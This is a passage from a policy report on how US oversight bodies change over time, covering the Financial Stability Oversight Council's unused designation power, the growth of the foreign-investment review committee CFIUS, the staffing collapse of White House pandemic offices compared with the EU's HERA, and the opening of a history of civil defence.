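The 2023 guidance removed most of the obstacles, but the council still designated no companies. The inactivity of the committee that handles designations helps to explain this. Its charter required it to meet every quarter, but the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), a review by the watchdogs of the council's member agencies, found that it did not meet once between December 2019 and July 2024. It missed about 18 meetings, the last few after the 2023 guidance took effect.

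Officials explained that the designations committee had had nothing to discuss because the council had not selected a company. Other committees did meet and were watching for risks. The member agencies agreed that the council could do its job without the designations committee. The inspectors general accepted this and suggested changing the charter so that the committee has to meet only when a company is under in-depth review. They declined to judge whether the 2023 guidance was good enough, because the council was about to replace it.

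The explanation is partly reasonable, since a committee has little to do without a case. But a committee that meets only once a company is already under review will not propose the first case. Staff who have not run a designation since 2014 will also have forgotten, or never learned, much of the process. The insurance expert is also missing from the attendance lists of the March, July and September 2026 meetings, although three of the four companies the council designated were insurers.

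One of the council's powers has withered, but the council as a whole has not. Money does not explain this, because the council is funded by fees on large banking groups and, unlike airport screeners, does not depend on Congress's annual spending bills. The U.S. Treasury counted 33 council staff in 2025 and planned for 30 in both 2026 and 2027.

### What the council does instead

Most of the council's work is now monitoring and discussion. Its staff prepare a quarterly review of financial risks and an annual report to Congress with recommendations. In 2025 Bessent set up working groups on market resilience, household finances, crisis preparation, and artificial intelligence. The AI group looks for ways to use AI in financial oversight and monitors the dangers of its spread through the industry, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FSOC*. By July 2026 the council and the Treasury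 had held four meetings on AI with companies and officials.

The council's committees change with the chair as easily as its guidance does. Under Yellen, the council had two committees on the financial risks of climate change, and in September 2025 it voted to close both. The Sierra Club objected in *Trump's Treasury Secretary Abandons Climate Risk Oversight at Great Cost to Americans* (2025) that rising insurance costs were already unsettling housing markets.

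The council's power to designate companies did not cover the banks that failed in 2023, because it applies only to companies that are not banks. Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March its depositors, most of whom held more than the government insures, tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank failed that weekend. Unlike AIG, Silicon Valley Bank had a parent company that the Federal Reserve already supervised, though Congress had loosened the rules for banking groups of its size in 2018.

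The officials who stopped the panic used other powers. The Treasury Secretary, on the advice of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, agreed to protect every deposit at both banks. The council brought the regulators together. Cointelegraph's *US Treasury’s Financial Stability Oversight Council held unscheduled, closed meeting* reported that, at that meeting later in the month, staff of the New York Federal Reserve concluded that the banking system remained sound. First Republic, a larger bank than either, failed on 1 May. The system held, but Silicon Valley Bank had failed under Federal Reserve supervision, which is what designation gives a company.

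### A lost safeguard or the wrong tool?

Critics of designation cite that episode and March 2020, when the Federal Reserve had to rescue money market funds, which many companies and households use almost like bank accounts. Investors were pulling out of many funds at once, so special supervision of any one fund would have done little. Designation can also be unfair, since a designated insurer bears costs that its competitors do not. The Investment Company Institute, the fund managers' trade association, welcomed the new proposal as a more tailored approach in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026).

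The softer approach has worked at least once. In 2012 the council publicly proposed reforms to money market funds after the Securities and Exchange Commission had failed to agree on any, and the commission adopted its own in 2014. But those reforms were not strong enough to prevent the run on the funds in 2020.

Those who regret the loss of the power point to the growth of lending by firms that are not banks, including the private credit funds that lend directly to companies. They also cite GE Capital, which shrank while under designation, though this evidence is only suggestive because General Electric had other reasons to leave finance. Their best argument is that the council could act too late. The council itself lists delay as the main drawback of its 2026 proposal, because trying other regulators first and analysing costs could hold up action on a threat that designation would address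 better. MetLife's case took 17 months without those extra steps, whereas AIG ran out of cash within days. The Act lets the council skip the notice and hearing in an emergency, but Federal Reserve supervisors would then have to learn about the company while it was collapsing.

The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Designation is a poor answer when the danger comes from what hundreds of firms are doing, as in 2020, or from a bank that already has a supervisor. It makes more sense for a single company whose risky business falls outside every regulator's authority, and even the 2019 guidance kept it for that case. The two sides disagree about whether the council could still designate such a company in time, and its record since 2014 gives little reason for confidence.

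A new Treasury Secretary can currently undo a predecessor's guidance in a matter of months, but Congress may end these changes of direction. The Investment Company Institute has urged the Senate to pass the FSOC Improvement Act, which would legally require the council to consider other remedies before designating a company. If the bill passes, restoring the power to designate a company without that step would take another act of Congress, and Congress last strengthened the system this much in response to a financial crisis.

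## The Committee on Foreign Investment and its successive expansions

The Treasury Secretary also chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which has gained powers while the stability council stopped using its own. President Gerald Ford created the committee in 1975 without the power to block investments. Congress passed major laws on its reviews in 1988, 2007 and 2018. Today the committee can examine foreign purchases of American companies, small foreign stakes in some of them, and land deals near military bases.

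The committee's nine voting members are the heads of the Treasury, State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House science office. The Secretary of Agriculture joins them for deals that involve farming. The committee considers only national security, and most foreign investment never comes before it.

### How a review runs

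In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS describes a process with strict time limits:

1. *Filing.* The buyer and the American company send the committee either a full notice or a short declaration. Filing is voluntary for most deals. It is compulsory for some that involve sensitive technology or a foreign government's stake.
2. *Review.* The committee has 30 days to answer a declaration, often by clearing the deal or asking for a full notice. It has 45 days to review a notice. Treasury and a second agency lead the work, and the Director of National Intelligence supplies an analysis of the threat.
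3. *Investigation.* If doubts remain, the committee can take another 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances.
4. *Mitigation agreement.* If conditions would contain the risk, the committee negotiates or imposes them. It may require the company to keep its data in the United States, for example, or to keep the foreign owner away from certain technology. Government agencies then monitor the company, often for years.
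5. *Presidential decision.* If conditions would not be enough, the committee can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to prohibit it.

Few deals reach the president for a decision. In seven cases filed in 2025, the companies abandoned the deal after the committee found no workable conditions or after they rejected the ones it proposed. Presidents have blocked 11 deals since 1988, nine of which had Chinese buyers.

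Companies file voluntarily because clearance gives them a "safe harbour", meaning the government will not normally reopen the deal. If they don't file, the committee can review the deal at any time, even years after it closes.

Staff ask three questions about each deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020): what the buyer could do and whether it intends to, what weakness the American business has, and how bad the consequences would be if someone exploited that weakness. For example, a Chinese company invested in the dating app Grindr without notifying the committee. The app held intimate information about Americans, which a foreign intelligence service could use for blackmail. The committee reportedly raised this concern in 2019, and the Chinese company agreed to sell without a presidential order.

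### Four alarms

Oil-exporting countries earned a great deal of money from the rise in prices after the 1973 embargo, and they invested some of it in American shares and government bonds. Some Americans suspected political motives. Ford ordered the new committee to study foreign investment, review deals with major implications for the national interest, and propose laws if necessary. A Treasury memorandum quoted by the Congressional Research Service gives another purpose, to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions". The committee met only ten times between 1975 and 1980. In 1979 a critic complained to Congress that the committee dealt with political questions and never asked whether foreign investment was good for the economy.

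The Defense Department gave the committee more work in the 1980s. In 1983 a Japanese company tried to buy an American maker of specialty steel but withdrew after the department classified the metals, which were used in military aircraft. Two years later another Japanese company was able to buy a maker of military ball bearings after it promised to keep production in the United States. That promise was an early version of a mitigation agreement.

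Concern about Japanese purchases led to the Exon-Florio amendment of 1988. Until then, a president who wanted to stop a takeover on security grounds had to declare a national emergency or rely on antitrust, environmental or securities law. The amendment let the president block a takeover if there was "credible evidence" that the foreign owner might threaten national security and no other law was adequate. An early draft also covered "essential commerce", but Congress removed those words after Treasury Secretary James Baker objected to them and President Reagan vetoed the first version of the trade bill partly because of them. The final law did not mention the committee, but Reagan delegated the reviews to it. In 1992 Congress added the Byrd amendment, which called for an investigation when a buyer acted for a foreign government and the deal could affect national security.

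In 2006 Dubai Ports World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, bought a British firm that ran commercial operations at six American ports. The committee had cleared the deal without an investigation because it concluded that the sale could not affect national security. Many members of Congress thought the Byrd amendment required an investigation. They introduced more than 25 bills on foreign investment, and Dubai Ports World sold the American operations to a unit of AIG.

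The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 wrote the committee into law, made its membership permanent, and extended the definition of national security to cover homeland security and critical infrastructure. It also required senior officials to certify to Congress that each deal they cleared left no unresolved national security concerns. The committee had already extended its reach without a new law in late 2006, when it approved a French company's purchase of Lucent, an American telecoms firm, on condition that it could reopen the case if the companies materially broke their agreement with the government. Business groups objected that approval would no longer be final.

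The last alarm was over Chinese investors buying minority stakes in American technology companies. The committee could review only deals that might give a foreigner control, but an investor with a board seat can learn a lot about a company's designs without controlling it. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) let the committee also review non-controlling stakes in companies that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, as well as deals for land near military sites. It made some filings compulsory and lengthened the first review from 30 days to 45. Congress also authorised filing fees, special hiring powers and $20 million a year for the committee.

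None of these laws took away a power that an earlier one had granted, and the 1988 test for blocking a deal survived both later acts. The committee's original task of following foreign investment in general has faded, but it still performs even minor duties, such as the yearly study the 2007 act ordered on investment from countries that boycott Israel or fail to ban terrorist groups. The study for 2025 found 13 acquisitions, ten of them by Saudi investors.

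Only one of the four alarms, the Dubai sale, came close to meeting Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The others built up over years, and none of the four involved an attack or a disaster. The committee grew anyway, perhaps because voters could easily picture the foreign buyers in each case.

### More cases, longer reviews

The figures below come from the Treasury Department's *Covered Transactions, Withdrawals, and Presidential Decisions 2008‐2012* and the committee's 2025 report. Short declarations did not exist until 2018.

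| Year | Notices | Declarations | Investigations | Notices withdrawn during investigation | Presidential decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 155 | – | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| 2009 | 65 | – | 25 | 2 | 0 |
| 2012 | 114 | – | 45 | 20 | 1 |
| 2016 | 172 | – | 79 | 21 | 1 |
| 2017 | 237 | – | 172 | 70 | 1 |
| 2022 | 286 | 154 | 163 | 87 | 0 |
| 2025 | 207 | 140 | 114 | 58 | 2 |

The number of notices partly follows the economy, as the slump of 2009 suggests. It also overstates the number of deals, because companies often withdraw a notice and file it again to get more time. In 2025 they refiled 51 of the 61 notices they withdrew. The share of notices that led to an investigation is a better sign of how closely the committee examines deals. It rose from 15 percent in 2008 to 73 percent in 2017, before FIRRMA, and was 55 percent in 2025.

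The committee's staffing grew more slowly than its caseload. GAO's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2018) reports that staff across the member agencies rose 11 percent between 2011 and 2016, from 82 to 91, while the number of reviewed deals rose 55 percent. Officials told GAO that they could review every deal companies submitted, but that they struggled to find the risky ones nobody had reported.

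FIRRMA's money helped increase staffing. The Treasury Department's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* lists the equivalent of 123 full-time Treasury staff on committee work in the 2025 budget year. The 2016 and 2025 counts use different methods, but Treasury alone probably now has more people on this work than all the agencies together had in 2016. The committee now routinely searches for unreported deals. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, looked into 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings.

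Old cases also add to the work, because many mitigation agreements stay in force for years, and a regulator needs staff to monitor them even in a year without new deals. The number in force rose from about five in 2000 to nearly 230 in 2022, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *CFIUS Volume Growth Calls for Reforms*, which summarises a later GAO audit. At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions.

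### Has national security become economic policy?

Neither Congress nor any administration has ever defined "national security" for the committee's purposes. Treasury officials have said that each member agency applies the meaning that fits its own legal mandate. A committee of nine agencies can therefore use nine definitions, and a new member such as Agriculture adds another.

The US Steel case is the strongest evidence that the meaning of "national security" has stretched. In January 2025 President Biden blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying the company. President Trump reopened the review and allowed the purchase later that year, under an agreement that gives the American government some rights in the company. Japan is a close ally, and the dispute was largely about jobs, plants and who should own a famous company. The phrase "essential commerce", which Congress dropped in 1988, would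 have covered those concerns.

Biden's order has some basis in the statute, whose list of factors begins with the domestic production needed for national defence, which plainly includes steel. But the law also requires credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security. The main fear was that Nippon Steel would cut capacity, an ordinary commercial decision that an American owner could have made without any review.

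TikTok fits the committee's purpose better. Its Chinese owner, ByteDance, had bought another video app, Musical.ly, and in 2020 Trump ordered it to undo the purchase. TikTok held data on a very large number of Americans, and Chinese law gives the state ways to demand a company's help. But the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) lists the order among those the government ultimately did not enforce. If the danger was as serious as Trump claimed in the order, it is hard to explain why the government let it continue for so long. In 2024 Congress passed a separate law to force a sale.

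The scope of the committee's review is also shifting in less famous cases. The law firm Covington, which represents companies before the committee, describes a debate among the member agencies over whether any foreign company should be allowed to buy the only supplier of a part for a major weapons programme. In the past, the buyer would simply have promised to keep supplying the part. Now, the firm reports, the talks can widen into an argument over whether the deal serves "America First" interests. That question is close to the net economic benefit test that most of the officials and experts GAO consulted in 2018 did not want to add.

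The defense of these expansions is that the threats changed. In 1975 no private company held the location, health records and messages of millions of people. A foreign government can now learn as much from a minority stake in a chip designer as it once could from buying a factory. American intelligence agencies judge that foreign governments are extremely likely to use a range of methods to obtain critical technology. In 2025, 166 of the filings involved companies that work on such technology.

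This reply is convincing for data, start-ups and land next to air bases, because officials can name something hostile that the foreign owner might do, but it is much less convincing for steel. Most of the committee's growth has therefore followed real changes in the danger, but the same legal language also lets a president bargain over jobs and investment. Because the filings are confidential, the public record seldom shows which is happening.

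### Faster reviews and rival programmes

In February 2025 Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, which promised a fast track for investors from allied countries and fewer "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements. Treasury responded with the Known Investor Program. In a pilot that began in May 2025, CFIUS asked a sample of its most frequent filers to complete a long questionnaire about themselves, so that staff would know them before their next deal. The programme does not change which deals the committee can review. As of September 2026, Treasury expected to start the full version in 2027 (Fitzgerald 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

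The pilot has had mixed results so far. Covington found that joining takes a lot of time and has not yet made reviews faster or more predictable. This isn't surprising, since a questionnaire about the buyer helps with only the first of the committee's three questions. Staff still have to examine the American company, which is different every time.

The policy has had more effect on mitigation. The committee imposed conditions on about 15 percent of notices in 2022 and 2023, and on about 8 percent in 2024 and 2025. In 2025 it also ended 23 agreements and signed 15 to clear new deals. Covington's *Efficiencies and Enforcement Trends in CFIUS and Related Regulations* (2026) noted that the committee seemed willing to end agreements once the original concern had gone. Few bodies created in an emergency give up old work this way, though the committee still has the legal power to impose such terms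 again.

But the committee asked for a full notice after 26 percent of declarations in 2025, up from 15 percent a year earlier. HSF Kramer, another law firm, suggests that the committee may have become more selective, or that government shutdowns left staff too little time. The law pauses the deadlines for every case when any member agency lacks funding, so the shutdowns of 2025 and 2026 paused them for more than 120 days in all.

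Covington also reports considerable turnover and fewer career staff, which leaves fewer experienced people to handle complicated cases. Visits to check that companies were keeping their agreements fell from 79 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Congress funded 138 Treasury posts in 2026, up from the 123 in use the year before, but the new posts may not be filled yet, and a new recruit lacks the experience of someone who has negotiated these agreements for fifteen years. Treasury has tried to add expertise with a new research office of scientists, engineers and data specialists.

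The same experienced officials are in demand elsewhere. Since 2018 the government has built several other programmes against foreign threats, including a Justice Department programme that limits foreign access to Americans' bulk personal data and a Commerce Department rule on internet-connected cars. Treasury also polices American investment abroad. On 22 October 2026 the office that runs the committee's daily work proposed a rule to ban more American investments in sensitive technology in China and other "countries of concern". The rule would add bans on AI and biotechnology deals, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Comments on the rule close on 7 December.

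Galvin and Hacker would call this layering. It could eventually shrink the committee's work without any repeal, because the president may block a deal only when other laws are inadequate. If the data programme already protects a company's records, the committee has less reason to demand its own conditions. The Justice Department has reduced its demands in data cases that have no close tie to China, and Covington thinks the new programme may be one reason.

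A 2026 White House strategy on science, technology and national security nevertheless proposes to expand the committee's authority over critical technology and to monitor some "greenfield" investments, in which a foreign company builds a new facility instead of buying an existing business.

### Why the committee kept up

One reason is the wording of the law, which lists ten specific factors for the committee to consider and then adds "such other factors" as the president or the committee finds appropriate. In 2022 President Biden used an executive order to direct the committee's attention to supply chains, cybersecurity and sensitive data, without a vote in Congress. The stability council's law has a similar catch-all phrase, but Judge Collyer used it against the council in the MetLife case. A foreign buyer is much less likely to win in court, because Congress barred the courts from reviewing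 a president's decision to block a deal, though in 2014 an appeals court ruled that a buyer must be able to see and answer the unclassified evidence.

The law's wording is open about which dangers the committee can consider but much more precise about which deals it can review, and the rules on deals did become outdated. Until 2018 the law covered only deals that gave a foreign buyer control, so the committee could not review minority stakes without control, however broadly it read "national security." In 2022 the committee found that it had no authority over a Chinese company's purchase of land near an air base in North Dakota. Treasury has since added military bases to the list of sites that the land rules protect. It could do this by regulation, whereas covering minority stakes took an act of Congress.

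It also helped that the committee already existed. Reagan could give the new powers of 1988 to officials who were already meeting, and Congress could add to their duties in 2007 and 2018 without deciding who would run a new agency. The member departments had reason to agree, since each kept its seat. This explanation is limited, though, because Congress and the White House have put many of the newer programmes elsewhere.

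The steady flow of cases probably mattered most. Between 1975 and 1980 the committee had a broad mandate and an established membership, yet it hardly met. After 1988 companies had a reason to file with it, because its approval protected their purchases. Each filing gave staff practice and showed them what foreign buyers wanted, and the agreements that followed gave them years of work. No company asks the stability council to designate it, so that council has to find its own cases and overcome the companies' resistance. The foreign investment committee has handled at least 65 notices every year since 2008, and by the time Congress wrote the 2018 law, its officials could describe from experience which deals were escaping review.

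## White House pandemic offices after Ebola and Covid-19

Companies bring their deals to the Committee on Foreign Investment because its approval protects them, but nobody outside government has a similar reason to go to the White House officials who prepare for pandemics. Two groups have done this work since the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014. One is a team at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's security and foreign policy staff, and the other is an office that Congress required by law in 2022. Both were empty by the end of July 2025.

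### The Ebola team and the merger of 2018

The American response to Ebola involved soldiers, aid workers, disease specialists and border officials from different departments, and President Obama appointed a temporary coordinator to make them work together. Afterwards the NSC set up a permanent directorate for global health security and biodefence. Its staff tracked outbreaks, briefed the president and settled arguments between departments about who should do what.

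A National Security Council directorate lasts only as long as the president wants it. In May 2018 President Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, merged the pandemic directorate into one that also covered weapons of mass destruction, and its head, Timothy Ziemer, left the administration. President Biden restored it by executive order on the day he took office in January 2021, when Covid-19 had killed about 400,000 Americans.

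The officials who carried out the merger denied that they had closed anything. Tim Morrison, who ran the new directorate, argued in the Washington Post in March 2020 that three teams had been doing overlapping work on arms control, terrorism and disease, and that a single team was stronger. The argument is reasonable because a natural outbreak and a deliberate release of a germ call for many of the same vaccines, laboratory tests and hospital beds.

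Some evidence supports Morrison. In September 2018 the administration published a biodefence strategy that covered natural, accidental and deliberate threats together (AHA, *Administration unveils biodefense strategy*). The Washington Times (2018) reported that an outside panel on biodefence praised the strategy, although Congress had ordered it before the merger. The merged directorate also kept watching for pandemics. The New York Times later found that the directorate received warnings about the new coronavirus in early January 2020 and was soon raising the option of shutting down large cities.

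But the merger removed a senior official who worked on nothing else. In 2019 the health department simulated a flu pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. The participating agencies were confused about who was in charge, which the old directorate had been responsible for settling.

Even so, keeping the directorate might not have changed much. Obama's staff had left their successors the pandemic playbook, a manual for the first weeks of an outbreak. Benen (2026), in *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team*, recalls that Trump's officials were briefed on it during his first year and then forgot about it. The directorate still existed that year. The merger probably reduced the pandemic team's influence somewhat, but a president who ignored the merged team's warnings could have ignored a separate team's too.

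### What Congress required

Congress tried to end this cycle with the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which it passed in December 2022 as part of a large spending law. The act created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy inside the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that work directly for the president. The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* gives its director a long list of duties, including to:

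- advise the president on pandemics and other biological threats;
- give departments strategic direction and help to clarify what each is responsible for;
- oversee the coordination of research on vaccines and treatments, and of their production and supply;
- make sure, as far as feasible, that the government acts on the lessons of drills and real outbreaks;
- appoint someone to deal with industry within ten days of the start of a federal response to a serious outbreak;
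- report to Congress every two years on threats, gaps and plans to close them.

The director has little power to enforce any of this. Departments keep their own budgets and legal powers, and the law "authorized" them to give the director information but did not require them to.

The law set no date for appointing a director, and Biden took about seven months to choose one. The White House announced in July 2023 that Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force major general, would start on 7 August. He was already running the restored NSC directorate. The new office replaced the temporary teams for Covid-19 and mpox, according to Springston's *Biden, Congress Transition to New Era of Pandemic Prevention* (2023).

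One of the office's two leaders under Biden later wrote in Think Global Health that the office led the domestic responses to a newer strain of mpox, Marburg virus and bird flu, and mapped the government's spending on vaccines, drugs and tests to find out what was missing. The former leader has an obvious interest in presenting the office well, but these claims are specific, and coordinating such work was the office's job under the law.

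Accounts of the office's size differ. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a peak of 15 employees in 2024, while Think Global Health gives a team of more than 20 experts. Neither explains its count. The law lets the director hire up to 25 employees and also borrow staff from other agencies and pay consultants, so the larger number probably includes some borrowed staff or consultants. A third figure, as many as 30, covers everyone in the White House who worked on biological security at the end of Biden's term, including the NSC's staff.

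### How both offices emptied

White House staff often leave when the president does, and the pandemic office was down to six people when Trump returned in January 2025. He did not name a director. The table shows what happened next, using figures from Think Global Health and NOTUS.

| Date | Pandemic office | NSC directorate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Six staff, no director | A small team from the Biden years |
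| End of June 2025 | Empty | Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, and few others |
| End of July 2025 | Empty | Empty, after Parker resigned |
| July 2026 | Sara Brenner, on loan from the health department | Rachel Idowu, as director of bioresponse |

Several news outlets, including NOTUS, reported that Parker had led the pandemic office. Think Global Health says that his appointment there never happened and that he worked only for the NSC. The Think Global Health account is more likely to be right because its author had helped run the office until that January.

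A White House spokesperson gave NOTUS much the same defence that Morrison had given in 2020, saying that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* argues that the separate office had divided pandemic preparedness from other biodefence, which is a reason to combine the work. But it also finds that the staff cuts left too few officials to deal with biological threats.

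The defence is much weaker for 2025 than for 2018, because a duty shared among three councils still needs staff to read the outbreak reports and call the departments. In 2018 Bolton moved the work to a team that had people to do it. In July 2025 the directorate that might have taken over the pandemic office's duties lost its last senior official. At times nobody in the White House worked solely on biosecurity, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*.

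Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, defends the administration's wider record in *How Donald Trump Can Fix US Biodefense*. He accuses Biden of underfunding preparedness and credits Trump with an order to strengthen biosecurity on his first day back and another in August 2025 to protect medical supply chains. Most federal preparedness work happens outside the White House. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) was still recruiting experts for two advisory boards in October 2026, according to its *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation's Health Preparedness* (2026). O'Brien's examples are evidence that biodefence continued, but they don't show that anyone was coordinating it, the job Congress had given the pandemic office.

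### The office at the end of 2026

Brenner, a doctor and former deputy head of the Food and Drug Administration, became director in early July 2026 with no staff. A former White House official told NOTUS that one person could not do the office's work alone. Benen counted two employees, apparently by including Idowu.

KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as the pandemic director on 10 November. Twenty days later the administration made her acting head of the FDA, which regulates the country's medicines and much of its food. ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) notes that an acting head can typically serve for 210 days. The announcement did not say clearly whether she would also keep the pandemic post. The office has withered, in this report's terms, because it still exists in law but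 the only person known to work there has been put in charge of a large agency elsewhere.

The KFF list also shows vacancies for the US Coordinator for Global Health Security and the director of the Office of National AIDS Policy, a White House office created during an earlier epidemic. That office also lost its staff in Trump's first term and returned under Biden.

### Why the law did not prevent this

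Under the law, the director "may" appoint "not more than 25" employees. The law sets no minimum, so an office with no employees doesn't violate that provision.

The president also chooses the pandemic office's director alone. The Senate must confirm the head of the FDA, and a separate law limits how long an acting head can serve while that post is vacant. Those rules force the White House to keep deciding how to fill the post, though they don't guarantee a permanent head, and the FDA has had a run of temporary ones. The pandemic office has no such deadline, and its director has no fixed term.

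The section of the law that created the office does not authorise any funds for it, so the office depends on what Congress and the White House allot each year. Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic* (2024) reported that in January 2024, five months after the office opened, Congress had still not passed that year's funding bills. An authorised sum might not have helped much, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* explains that many provisions of a related preparedness law, mostly permissions to spend, expired by September 2023, yet Congress continued to provide funding. A dedicated source of income would give the office more security. Fees on large banking groups pay for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which kept about thirty staff after it stopped using its main power.

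The office's least obvious weakness is that nobody outside government uses it regularly. Passengers would notice within an hour if airport screeners stopped work, and companies would soon notice if the foreign investment committee did. The pandemic office serves other officials, so few people outside government would notice if it stopped work when there was no outbreak.

This also makes the law hard to enforce in court, because American courts usually require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, and someone who might be less safe in a future pandemic would struggle to show one. Congress could hold hearings or attach conditions to the White House budget, but a majority from the president's party has little reason to embarrass him over an office that most voters have never heard of.

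### Outbreaks without the office

According to NOTUS, the office's absence coincided with a record measles outbreak, hantavirus on a cruise ship, a parasite on lettuce and a large Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The timing is weak evidence of cause, because the office would have mattered more in some of these outbreaks than in others.

The White House pandemic office could probably have done little about measles, which a headline in CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* describes as endemic in the United States again. States run most vaccination programmes. Childhood vaccination rates were already falling before 2025, and twenty coordinators in Washington would not have reversed that trend. The lettuce parasite causes cyclosporiasis, an intestinal illness that does not spread directly from person to person. The American Hospital Association reported 15,716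 confirmed cases since 1 May 2026, but tracing contaminated food is routine work for the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

Ebola is a better test, since the 2014 epidemic led to the creation of the first directorate. In July 2026 the Congo epidemic was on course to become the largest on record, according to NOTUS. A response abroad needs diplomats, aid money, disease specialists and perhaps soldiers, and one former official said that somebody sometimes has to "break the tie" between agencies. But the administration had also cut the CDC's global health work and the US Agency for International Development. If the American response was slower than in 2014, those cuts could explain it even if the empty office had no effect.

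Under Biden, the White House pandemic office wrote a new playbook for biological incidents, which its departing staff gave to the NSC. A former official told NOTUS that the Trump administration seemed to have consulted the playbook but might not be following it. American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, found it unclear which plans now guide the federal response and requested the records in July 2026.

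A policy on dangerous research also came out late. In 2025 Trump paused "gain-of-function" research, which can make germs more harmful to people, and ordered new guidelines within 180 days. A year later they were still missing, and a former official blamed constant turnover among the staff responsible. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a policy released in July 2026 that appears to be the overdue one. The pandemic office had helped push this kind of policy through under Biden, so its absence plausibly contributed to the delay, though well-staffed offices miss deadlines too.

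At least one of the office's legal duties came due while it had no staff. By law, its second two-yearly report to Congress was due at the end of June 2026, a few days before Brenner's appointment. From January 2025 until Brenner's appointment, the office also had no director to name the industry contact that the law requires during a serious outbreak.

By August 2026 the White House was trying to rebuild its expertise. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) attributes this largely to concern that AI could help make biological weapons. The new research policy also calls for a group of agencies to monitor the overlap between AI and biology. As Higgs would expect, attention to the threat returned in a new form. The office was created mainly because of Covid-19, and a team that works mainly on deliberate attacks may pay less attention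 to the next natural virus.

### Success that nobody sees

Supporters and critics of the office both find it hard to judge. If officials stop an outbreak early, the public sees a small outbreak, as it would have if the virus had never been very dangerous. Think Global Health describes preparedness as "invisible until it's missing". The outbreaks of 2025 and 2026 show that even then, it is hard to tell how much preparedness was missing.

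Elections give presidents less reason to fund disaster preparation than relief. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results by county. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Their data covered events such as storms and floods, so the $15 figure may not apply to pandemics. The incentive to favor relief probably does, and it may be stronger because pandemics are rarer.

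Think Global Health cites an estimate that the chance of another pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 within ten years is more than one in four. If the chance is exactly one in four and the risk is the same every year, a president has about an 11 percent chance of facing such a pandemic in a four-year term. About eight in nine presidents could therefore leave the office empty for a term without facing one. Cutting the office is certain to save a little money immediately, while any resulting harm will usually fall on a successor.

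### Europe's permanent staff

In September 2021 the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, responded to Covid-19 by creating the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) as one of its own departments. HERA's legal basis was weaker than the American office's, because the Commission set it up by its own decision and could end it the same way. But most of HERA's staff are permanent civil servants, who keep their jobs when the political leadership changes. The Commission also planned a budget of about €6 billion for 2022 to 2027.

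HERA makes purchases as well as coordinating. It bought mpox vaccine for European countries in 2022, and in 2024 it arranged for 15 countries to buy bird flu vaccine together, so health ministries and manufacturers would notice if it lost its staff.

These arrangements protect the staff better than the budget. In 2024 European governments took about €1 billion from the EU health programme that partly funds HERA, to pay for other priorities. Unlike the American office, HERA has not yet faced a new leader who wants to close it, because Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president who proposed it, won a second term in 2024.

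## From civil defence against nuclear attack to disaster relief

The White House pandemic office did little between outbreaks that anyone outside government would notice. American civil defence officials had the same problem in the 1950s, because they were preparing for a Soviet nuclear attack that never came. Most of them worked for states and cities that had floods, fires and storms every year, so they took on those as well. Over four decades, disaster relief replaced preparing for an attack as their main job. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which took over both jobs, now coordinates federal help after disasters and pays much of the cost.

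### Local officials find other uses

President Roosevelt created an earlier civil defence body, the Office of Civilian Defense, in 1941. It recruited millions of volunteers to watch for enemy aircraft and rehearse blackouts, then moved them into health and welfare work as the danger of invasion faded. President Truman nevertheless closed the office at the end of the war (Roberts, 2014, *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era*).

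The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Congress responded with the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950, which created the Federal Civil Defense Administration to promote shelters, warn the public and organise the states. The shelter programme never came close to its goal. In 1960 Congress collected reports from 35 states and 66 cities, which together had counted only 1,565 home fallout shelters.

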